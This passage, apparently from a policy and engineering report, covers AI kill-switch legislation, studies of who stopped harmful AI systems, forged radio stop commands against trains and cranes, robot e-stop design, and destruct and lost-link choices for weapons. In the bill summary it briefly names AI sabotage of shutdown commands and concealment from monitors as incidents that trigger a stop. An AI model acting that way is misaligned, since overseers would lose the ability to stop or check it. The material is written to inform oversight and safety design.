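| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident of a listed kind | Introduced in July; no vote yet |
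| California's executive order of September 2026 | Nobody; it asked officials to study the idea | Not applicable | Signed; the resulting report appeared in November |
| California's recommendations of November 2026 | State officials | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Not binding; the governor wants a law within weeks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No public authority; the user's own overseers may press the button | When the overseers see fit | Enacted in 2024, with a later start proposed for high-risk systems |

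Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users and shut it down. Most makers of delivery robots would fall well below those thresholds.

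The Secretary could order a proportionate stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The incident that prompts the order could be unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but it could also be sabotage of a shutdown command or concealment from a monitor, so the government would not have to wait for deaths. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

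The bill has three practical gaps. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the Secretary is to stop one in progress. Incidents during "structured testing" don't count, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have covered it. The bill also sets no end date for a stop order and no conditions for lifting it, so restart authority would depend on each order's wording.

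California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's executive order on 18 September. It gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law might require companies to install a kill switch. The order itself did not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to have such a switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

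The agencies' report recommends much more than the order did. Officials could halt a model immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the shutdown order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, officials could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

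None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has had legislation drafted and wants it passed before he leaves office. Lawmakers return on 7 December.

The European rule gives the business that uses a machine the power to stop it. Under Article 14(4)(e), the supplier of a high-risk AI system must let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to rest in a safe state. The business appoints the overseers. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button, although authorities can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

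The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may allow a restart. Another article requires the user to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous, but the supplier writes the instructions and the user may have no independent way to find the danger. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

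Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Korea's is unusually broad, allowing the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. Because so many agencies can order a shutdown and none is designated to do it, each may wait for another to act. Vietnam's law is clearer about who must do what. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorized agencies can also demand its suspension.

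### Who stopped the AI systems that did harm

In Perez's study of 1,213 incidents, about 80% had no stop. In the other 241, the developer or another private organisation withdrew the system in 76 cases. Agencies or other executive bodies ordered a stop in 58, and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, stopped the remaining 32.

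In 133 of the 241 cases, or 55%, the stop came from an agency, a court or an infrastructure provider. That is decent evidence that outsiders with authority matter, but the count probably understates the role of makers. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so a maker who quietly halts a machine before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear there. The coding rules also exclude stops made after the harm is over. When a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the case as having no stop.

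Of the 51 physical harms for which the technology to stop the system was missing, only 24 involved vehicles or robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Makers may lack the means to stop a machine more often than they lack the authority, but for machines that move, the evidence for this is weaker than the total of 51 suggests.

The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly chosen for their difficulty, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most incidents had no stop could still hold even with many such errors.

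### Should the government hold a switch?

Lieu argues that the June directive shows why the government needs a power designed for shutdowns. Officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. A public power also addresses the conflict of interest, because an official doesn't lose revenue when the machine stops. And if the law sets the required evidence and the appeals process in advance, a company has better protection than Anthropic had in June.

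Critics worry most about the people who depend on the system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose their workflows overnight, and that a switch used too aggressively could do economic harm. Small companies may suffer most because they tend to rely on a single model. Others doubt that the switch would work. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares it to shutting down the internet globally, because people run so many different models and agents. That objection is serious for a universal switch but much weaker for a robotaxi fleet, where one company controls all the cars.

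Officials can also stop too much, and lifting the order doesn't always undo the damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the department issued a similar one. Perez recounts that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

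The government can have the authority to order a machine stopped without having its own means of stopping it. A direct link from a ministry to every robot would be an attractive target for an enemy, and the official using it would know less than the maker about how to stop the robot safely. It is safer for the official to give the order and the maker to carry it out, through controls that the law requires the maker to maintain and test. Perez proposes that each order name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and say who may certify that operation can resume. Those terms would suit robots as well as software, but a person trapped under a robot would still need a stop button within reach.

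If the maker refuses to stop the machine, the government needs someone else who can. Perez would let an agency give emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power or host the model. Engineers have also proposed chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation, so the maker can't keep the machine running by doing nothing. But if the renewal server fails, every machine that relies on it will stop without good reason. A robot with such a chip should therefore have enough time after a missed renewal to finish crossing the road and park.

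## Securing a stop sent by radio or network

If a company wants only its duty managers to be able to stop a machine by radio, the receiver must authenticate each command, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it. If the receiver instead obeys every correctly formed command, anyone in range with a suitable transmitter can stop the machine, whether or not the company has authorised them.

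Designers of older railway and crane radios often left this check out. They guarded against accidents such as interference and garbled messages, commonly with a checksum, which is a number calculated from the message that lets the receiver detect changes caused by noise. But a forger can calculate a correct checksum too.

### Trains halted by strangers in Poland

Polish railways have an emergency signal called radio-stop, which immediately halts every train whose radio is tuned to the same channel. The sender doesn't need to know which trains are approaching, which is useful when something is blocking the line. But the older analogue signal doesn't identify its sender.

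On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody used radio stop signals to halt about 20 passenger and freight trains in Poland. Gizmodo's *Poland's Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* reports that the sender mixed the signals with Russia's national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin, and that services resumed within hours. Three days later, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

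Police arrested two men in Białystok, in eastern Poland, that Sunday, one of them a serving police officer. Prosecutors accused them of sending three stop signals that morning. Suspicion had fallen on Russia, but Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that a leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were probably a prank. The police force dismissed the officer, and a court detained both men for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023).

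Poland's rail network operator promised to replace its analogue radios faster, but train companies had to replace theirs too. The infrastructure ministry told parliament that the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a stop signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The analogue system could be switched off completely only once GSM-R, a digital railway radio system, was running. The ministry couldn't say when that would be, because the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

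GSM-R was due to be in service on about 1,500 kilometres of line by March 2026, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026). The contract covers about 13,800 kilometres, so many Polish trains will probably remain vulnerable to false stops for years.

### The brake link on American freight trains

Some American freight trains are so long that the crew needs a device on the last wagon to report its condition by radio. The locomotive can also order this device to apply the rear brakes. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an outsider could forge that order. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) says that the link relies on a checksum and that CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness.

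The rail industry had known about the vulnerability for a long time. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that someone told the Association of American Railroads (AAR) about it in 2005, and that the researcher Neil Smith found it independently in 2012. Smith says the AAR wanted proof from a real railway, which would have been dangerous to obtain. The AAR disputed Smith's account in 2016.

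Smith and CISA still disagree about how easy an attack would be. Smith says someone could take over a train's brakes from far away with inexpensive equipment. A CISA official told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the railway lines, specialised equipment and deep technical knowledge, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Those requirements would offer some protection to the national network, but much less to the crew of a single targeted train.

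The AAR chose a more secure replacement in April 2025, and upgrades were due to begin in 2026. Ondas (2025), which helped develop the new standard and hopes to sell equipment for it, estimates that railways must upgrade about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 rear devices. Smith expects this to take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion, according to CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US*. On that timeline, some trains will still use the old link in the early 2030s.

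### Cranes that started again after a stop

Crane operators often work from the ground with a radio remote that has buttons for moving the load and a red emergency stop button. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) tested remotes from seven makers. Remotes from all seven were vulnerable to a replay attack, in which somebody records a genuine command and sends it again later. The researchers moved full-sized cranes at working sites, with permission.

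Each remote had a pairing code that identified it to the receiver. This kept neighbouring cranes from responding to each other's remotes, but the code wasn't secret, and one maker had printed it on the case. Another maker's remotes used a code that changed with every message, as car keys do, but the receiver never checked it.

The emergency stop was no better protected than any other button. An attacker could record the stop command and replay it indefinitely to keep the crane out of use, perhaps while demanding money. Worse, in every case the researchers could switch the machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. One product also allowed an attacker to pair a new remote with the crane, which then ignored the operator's own remote, including its stop button.

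Some makers had already issued software updates by the time Andersson and colleagues published. To install one, someone usually has to climb to the receiver, open its case and connect a cable. At one factory the researchers visited, nobody had touched a crane's radio since it was installed in 2012. The existence of updates is therefore weak evidence that most cranes are now safe.

### Is a forged stop only a nuisance?

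Ireneusz Merchel, the head of Poland's rail network, argued in August 2023 that false stops never endangered anyone. They delayed passenger trains by less than 20 minutes, and in some cases by less than a minute, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Merchel explains that the dispatcher and driver immediately check whether a signal was genuine, and trains move off within minutes if it was not. He also credits Radio Stop with preventing many dangerous incidents, which is a good reason to keep it running until a replacement is ready.

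This is a fair defence of a signal that can only stop trains, but CISA warns that forged commands on the American brake link could "induce brake failure". An attacker could then cause a missed stop by leaving the driver unable to halt the train. No public test has shown this on a moving train, so nobody outside the industry can judge how likely it is. But Siemens, which makes some of the affected equipment, repeats the warning in its notice to customers, and a railway can't safely wait for an accident to confirm it.

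Even in Poland, some officials consider false stops dangerous. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from the internal security agency (ABW), describes a 57-year-old man caught in the act in April 2025. The agency says he had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year and risking a major disaster. It doesn't explain how the disaster would have happened, but a train is harder to evacuate on a bridge than at a platform.

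False stops can also make staff careless about real ones, just as spurious trips erode plant operators' trust in a shutdown system. In Poland, a quick check keeps the disruption from each false stop small, but this depends on the dispatcher continuing to take the check seriously.

### Three ways to carry a stop

The simplest secure stop is a button wired to the machine. It needs no authentication because whoever presses it has to be at the machine, where other people can see them and they can probably see the danger. Engineers usually design the machine to stop when the current through the wire is interrupted, so a cut cable also stops it. But a wired button is useless to an operator a mile away or a bystander who can't safely get near the machine.

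An operator can stop a machine from a distance by sending a signed message. In a common version, the remote and the receiver hold the same secret key. The remote calculates a short code from the key and the command, then sends the command and code together. The receiver repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code except by an extremely lucky guess.

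A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, because a recorded message still carries a valid signature. The remote therefore numbers its messages and uses the number in calculating each signature, and the receiver rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The receiver should accept any higher number, not just the next one, because the operator may have pressed buttons while out of range. If a replacement remote starts from one, the receiver would reject its messages, so staff should test the stop whenever they change a remote.

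A machine can require a regular "keep running" signal, called a heartbeat, and halt if it receives none for a set time, instead of waiting for a stop command. With a three-second limit, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel up to 4.5 metres after losing contact before it began to brake. A shorter limit reduces that distance but makes the robot stop more often when the radio link is merely poor.

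A heartbeat needs authentication at least as much as a stop command. A forged stop command halts a machine unnecessarily, but a forged heartbeat keeps it running when it should halt. Andersson and colleagues forged heartbeats in an attack on one maker's remotes, sending false signals that the operator was still within range.

| Stop channel | If somebody jams the radio | If the key is lost or stolen | If the remote's battery dies |
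|---|---|---|---|
| Wired button | It still works | There is no key to lose | There is no remote |
| Signed stop message | The stop doesn't arrive | Whoever has the key can stop the machine, and its owner may be unable to | Nobody can send the stop |
| Signed heartbeat | The machine stops | Whoever has the key may be able to keep the machine running | The machine stops |

Signing a stop command does not prevent it from being jammed. A machine that receives no signal must either keep running and risk missing a stop command, or halt and let anyone with a jammer stop it without authority. Halting is the better choice for most civilian machines that are safe when stationary, but armed forces may choose differently for weapons that an enemy will try to jam.

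A heartbeat also makes the machine depend on its radio network. Germany's railways already use GSM-R, the system that Poland is introducing. Moulson (2026) reports in *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* that in June 2026 workers replacing a GSM-R component halted every train in Germany for about two hours. A designer who adopts a heartbeat should therefore count routine maintenance among the likely causes of wrongful stops.

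Designers can combine a signed heartbeat, a signed stop command and a wired button in one robot. The robot then halts within moments when the operator presses stop and a little later if the link fails, and people beside it can stop it with the button, which works without any radio.

### How Spot separates stopping from driving

Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, uses such a combination. To operate it, a person needs an account that the robot's owner provides and controls, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024). They also need a lease, the right to drive the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a way to take the lease from the current driver by force, but reserves it for a human who knows what they are taking control from.

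The right to stop Spot is separate from the right to drive it, so the owner can let a guard do one without the other. The owner can register one or more devices, such as a guard's tablet, as stop-holders, and each must keep checking in within its own time limit. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* gives a stop-holder three settings, which cut motor power immediately, make the robot sit down before cutting power, or allow the motors to run. If any stop-holder sends a stop command or misses its time limit, the motors shut off.

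Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting the power abruptly makes Spot drop, and recommends the gentler setting where possible. The same trade-off applies to humanoids, although a four-legged robot has a shorter distance to fall.

At each check-in, Spot sends a new number and the stop-holder must return the matching answer, so replaying an old answer won't work. But the rule for computing the answer is public and uses no secret key, so a correct answer proves only that a working device is responding. Spot relies on the account login to establish whose device it is.

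Each additional stop-holder adds a device that can fail and stop the machine. If each tablet loses contact once in 100 hours of operation, a robot that must stay in contact with five tablets will stop about once every 20 hours. As under the earlier rule, any one of n holders can stop the machine, but so can a flat battery in any one of their tablets.

Anyone who can change the list of people allowed to stop a robot has a more dangerous power than the people on it. Sending Spot a new list removes everyone on the old one, but it also cuts motor power at once. This prevents anyone from quietly taking away a guard's ability to stop the robot while it is walking. Someone could still register only their own tablet and then restart the robot, so the owner should let very few people change the list.

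Since version 3.3 of its software, Spot can run with no registered stop-holder. A newer service lets the owner set a series of responses to lost contact instead. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts to return along its route after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and switches itself off after 60. This suits an inspection robot that sometimes walks through a radio dead spot in an empty plant, but 25 seconds is far too long to wait for a stop near people.

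Spot also has a physical stop button on its rear, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. A visitor without an account can press it, but must reach the back of the moving robot to do so.

### Emergency access without the usual check

Every check will occasionally lock out someone who should get through, such as a firefighter who has no account or an operator whose key has stopped working. Designers can provide emergency access that skips the usual check but records each use for someone to review. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", by analogy with a fire alarm.

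Engineers who design implanted heart devices have argued for years about radio access to them. Doctors use a device called a programmer to adjust a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator by radio. *Security Mechanism Based on Hospital Authentication Server*, a 2014 paper, reports that researchers had attacked a commercial defibrillator and an insulin pump, and that the implants then on sale had no security mechanisms. In 2017 the manufacturer Abbott recalled 465,000 pacemakers in the United States and 280,000 elsewhere. *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care* explains that a hacker could have drained the batteries or made the pacemakers pace the heart wrongly.

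Those cases are reasons for a strict check, but a patient who collapses far from home could die because the hospital doesn't have the key. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?* lists availability among the essential security requirements, so that authorised users can still get in during an attack on the device. The 2014 paper proposes that a hospital server control access, so that the decision doesn't depend on one doctor having the right key. That would help in a connected emergency room, but not in an ambulance with no signal.

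Manufacturers have also limited what anyone can do from a distance. A medic quoted in *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* said that doctors could read data from pacemakers remotely but could not reprogram them, because the makers feared liability if someone compromised a device. A doctor must be with the patient to change the settings, so physical presence is part of the check, as it is with a wired button.

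Emergency access is easier to justify for most robots than for implants, because the person using it only needs to stop the robot, whereas switching off a pacemaker may kill the patient. Reviewing the log afterwards can deter misuse and help the owner improve the rules, but it can't undo an injury. Designers should therefore let people skip the security check only for actions whose harm is small or reversible, and never let the same override drive the robot or erase the log.

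The log should record the time, the robot's position and, where the law allows, its camera footage. Otherwise the reviewer may not be able to tell whether a firefighter or a thief opened the emergency panel. The reviewer should also examine stop requests that the normal check rejected, because a lockout during a real emergency is easy to miss if nobody was hurt.

### When a check is worth adding

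A check is worth adding if the wrongful stops it prevents would do more harm than delaying or locking out genuine ones. The earlier cost model, which assumed one emergency in a thousand weeks and a loss of $1,000,000 for each missed stop, gives a rough estimate of the harm from missed stops. Under those assumptions, a check that causes 1% of otherwise successful stops to fail costs $10 a week on average.

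The percentages in the table below are again illustrative. The last two columns give the rate of forged stops above which each check does more good than harm, assuming it blocks every forged stop.

| Check | Genuine stops locked out | Genuine stops delayed until too late | Cost per week | Worth adding if a wrongful stop costs $1,000 and forgeries are at least this frequent | If it costs $20,000 |
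|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic signature | 1% | 0% | $10 | One every 100 weeks | One every 2,000 weeks |
| Password typed on a tablet | 10% | 10% | $200 | One every 5 weeks | One every 100 weeks |
| Phone call to a control room | 10% | 40% | $500 | One every 2 weeks | One every 40 weeks |

An automatic signature is worth having on almost any radio stop, because the receiver checks it in a fraction of a second. Trend Micro named weak or missing cryptography among the basic failings of the crane remotes. Building cryptography into a new remote should cost little compared with the crane, but replacing equipment already in use is much more expensive. Merchel estimated that new radios for Poland's railways would cost about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would have to pay.

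Requiring a password or phone call is harder to justify for a stop, particularly where harm happens within seconds. These checks suit the restart command much better, because a slow restart doesn't delay a rescue. A strict check on restarting could have kept an outsider from switching a crane back on after its operator had stopped it.

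## Military machines and the enemy who wants them stopped

An army has to assume that a well-funded enemy is always trying to forge stop commands, whereas a crane's owner has to worry about an occasional prankster or blackmailer. Every wrongful stop helps the enemy, because an attack drone that turns back or destroys itself without cause is one fewer to shoot down. The enemy also jams the radio links that would carry a genuine stop command, so designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon should do when it receives no signal.

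Failing to stop a machine is also worse in war, because a weapon that its operator should have called off may kill people who were never lawful targets. Armed forces have accepted that risk most fully with nuclear missiles, which could kill far more people by mistake than any other machine.

### Why deployed missiles have no destruct receiver

When the United States tests a missile, a range safety officer can destroy it by radio if it strays off course. The physicist Frankel (1990) recounts in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that an officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II during a test flight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, an officer destroyed its boosters the same way. But when Frankel wrote, no nuclear missile on duty carried a receiver for a destruct command.

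Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, had refused to fit its missiles with self-destruct mechanisms. According to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. General Thomas Power, who once led the command, warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. In terms of the earlier calculation, they thought a wrongful stop would do so much harm that it was better to have no stop at all.

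That decision was hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each had promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy any of its own weapons launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to disarm or destroy a weapon in flight.

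Crews on the ground had cruder methods. On 10 January 1984, a computer fault made a Minuteman III missile with three warheads appear to be starting its own launch sequence. Security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk, but the air force had a procedure for parking the truck because it didn't consider the risk zero.

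### Frankel's destruct-after-launch system

Frankel proposed fitting deployed missiles with a receiver that would destroy them in flight if it received the right code. Sensors would first have to detect the launch. Early-warning satellites were already used to detect the heat of Soviet rocket exhausts and could detect American ones too. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay to avoid revealing where it came from.

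A control centre would then establish whether anyone had authorised the launch. If nobody had, it would send the destruct code by satellite and tell the threatened country where to look. Sending the code is technically easy. Frankel calculated that a satellite would need a transmitter of at most 12 watts, about the power of an LED bulb.

It is harder to convince the target country that the danger is over. Switching off the warhead would be the cheapest method, but the country's radar would still show a missile coming, and its leaders might retaliate. They might also suspect that a conventional explosion was a trick. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead itself at very low yield, far above the earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean and climb until radar could detect it.

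Frankel would give the power to destroy a missile to the leaders who can order a launch, since only they can say which launches they authorised. If they delegate launch authority in a crisis, they must delegate the authority to destroy missiles to the same level. Below that level, different people should control launching and destroying. Otherwise, a crew that fired without orders could also decide whether to stop its own missile.

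### What an enemy could do with the destruct code

An enemy would have little chance of guessing the code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the receiver would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts, the chance of success against one missile would be about one in 43 million.

Theft is a more serious danger. Frankel suggested storing the codes in several places, so that a spy at one missile field could endanger only a small part of the arsenal. The government could also split each code among several centres and require a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. But no storage scheme can eliminate the risk, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

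Frankel's answer was a second code to disable the destruct receiver. In peacetime and during a crisis, the receiver would respond to the destruct code. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, they could send the disable code. No later radio message could turn the receiver back on, so a stolen destruct code would be useless.

This is a good answer to theft, but it raises the question of who should hold the disable code. If only the top leaders hold it, as Frankel suggests, they have to get it to the missiles when an attack may have cut their communications. They could send it before the launch order, but only if they were already certain they would launch. If the missile crews held it, a crew that launched without orders could turn off the device meant to stop them. A government that expects to lose its communications early in a war would still have a reason to refuse the receiver.

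Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the receiver would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Another objection is that a president who could destroy missiles in flight might launch some to "play chicken", intending to abort them at the last moment. Frankel thought the history of the nuclear age made this unrealistic. Yet Frankel also argued that the receiver would make a country's threat to launch on warning of an attack more credible, because its leaders would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the warning was false. The threat becomes more credible only if leaders become more willing to launch, so the worry about recklessness deserves more weight than Frankel gave it.

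In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices again, for the United States, Russia and other countries. According to Cole (2001), he argued that they would protect against a launch by a renegade colonel or terrorists more cheaply and effectively than missile defences. The case for a receiver is strongest for a launch like that, when a single missile flies in peacetime and every communication link still works, and weakest in the all-out war the generals were planning for.

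### Always and never

Armed forces face a similar tradeoff before launch, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work without that order. A safeguard against unauthorised use can also block authorised use.

The best-known safeguard is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a closely held code, so a person who seizes the weapon can't necessarily use it. The United States already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons when it began fitting these locks to those overseas in the 1960s. In 1990, Frankel noted, thousands of weapons on American naval vessels still had no such lock, and the Navy relied on the crews to follow procedures. If its missiles had locks, a submarine that lost contact before receiving the code would be unable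 to fire them.

The American nuclear launch protocol keeps launch authority in the president's hands and also allows a rapid response to an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The president proves their identity by answering a challenge from a coded card, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon's war room then sends the order and the unlock codes straight to the crews. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, writes that the system's designers meant it to enable a launch quickly, not block one. By contrast, the Air Force requires safeguards in the weapons' software that make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association.

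A launch lock keeps a weapon from being fired if the unlock code doesn't arrive, whereas a missile with a destruct system flies on to its target if the destruct code doesn't arrive. A stolen destruct code is also easier to use, because the thief needs only a way to transmit it, while a thief with an unlock code still has to get hold of a weapon. But a lock can't help leaders who change their minds after launch.

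The retired submarine commanders firmly opposed locks. They also disliked destruct receivers, but somewhat preferred them to locks because a receiver would leave a commander free to fire. Frankel conceded that locks would be much cheaper.

For drones and other weapons that fly into jamming, the comparison favours putting the strictest check before launch, when the crew has time to authenticate an order and the enemy is usually too far away to interfere. An army that skips this check because it expects to be able to recall the weapon is relying on a communications link that the enemy will try to cut.

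### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

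A jammed weapon that has strayed outside its area or run out of time has to end the attack, because it can't receive the input it would need to continue. A weapon that loses contact while still within its limits may carry on, so the enemy can't cancel every attack just by jamming. How well this rule protects civilians therefore depends on how tightly the commander sets those limits.

The directive gives a weapon's users the power to deactivate it, and requires controls with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Designers must also provide cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the possible consequences of the weapon attacking something by mistake or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Limiting who can shut the weapon down and protecting it against interference makes sense when the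 people nearest the weapon may be the ones it is attacking.

Those clauses may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written during the review, argued for clearer definitions instead of a new approach. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether the Pentagon has replaced it.

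### Operators who can call off an attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The circling gives the operator time to change their mind, which a ballistic missile's launch crew doesn't have.

The American company Anduril makes two such drones, the Altius 600 and 700. Just Security reports that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator decides whether to engage or abort. That puts the operator "in the loop", because the drone doesn't attack without their consent.

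While the link works, a drone that needs an operator's consent to attack and one that attacks unless the operator objects can lead to the same decisions. If the enemy jams the link, the drone that needs consent doesn't attack, so the jamming protects the target. The other drone attacks, and an operator who has just seen a school bus beside the target can't stop it. A buyer should therefore ask what the drone does when it loses the link, since "human control" could describe either arrangement.

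Some weapons combine the two. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected even if the connection failed. In practice, operators flew them until the final dive. To stop a weapon used this way, the enemy has to break the link before the operator chooses a target, and civilians are at risk only if something changes in the last seconds before impact.

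### What a jammer gains from each lost-link behaviour

Lost-link behaviour is what a machine does when it loses contact with its operator. For most civilian machines, stopping is the best choice. A weapon's designers can choose from several behaviours, and the enemy will try to learn which one they picked.

| Behaviour | What the enemy gains by jamming | What it means for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
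| Continue the attack | Very little | The operator can't call off a mistaken attack |
| Return to base | The attack fails, and the drone's route may reveal where it came from | The army keeps the drone and can send it again |
| Loiter until the link returns | Time to escape or to shoot the drone down | The operator may regain control, but the drone uses up its fuel |
| Self-destruct | It loses a threat for the price of some radio noise | The enemy can't capture the drone, but debris falls on whoever is below |

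When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone should first fly back to where the link last worked. If it loiters where it lost contact, it stays inside the jammed area and may never hear from its operator again. It also needs a fallback for when its fuel runs low. Returning can fail if the drone navigates by satellite, because the enemy can jam those signals too.

Whether drones should continue or return when the enemy jams their links depends on the target. Suppose that operators with working links would call off 5 of every 100 attacks, and that the enemy jams all 100. If the drones return, they avoid the harm from those 5 attacks but also abandon the 95 that operators would have allowed. Returning is better only if letting one of the 5 go ahead does more than 19 times as much harm as abandoning one of the 95. A commander attacking warships far out at sea would probably let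 the drones continue, while one attacking a vehicle in a crowded town should have them turn back.

Once the enemy learns that jamming sends the drones home, it has a reason to jam every attack it can reach, so a setting that cancelled few attacks in trials may cancel most attacks in a war. If jamming achieves nothing, the enemy may save its equipment for other uses, and the operators may keep their links and their ability to call off an attack. But an army can't count on this, because the enemy will often jam for other reasons.

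A commander can also change the setting during the flight. A drone that hasn't yet received an approved target could return when it loses its link. After approval, it could continue for two or three minutes and then dive into a spot the commander had confirmed was empty. The time limit should be short because the approval becomes less reliable as people move around.

Another approach is to use a link that the enemy can't jam with radio noise. If a drone trails an optical fibre, its operator can still call off an attack, although the fibre limits the drone's range and may snag or break.

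### The V2U

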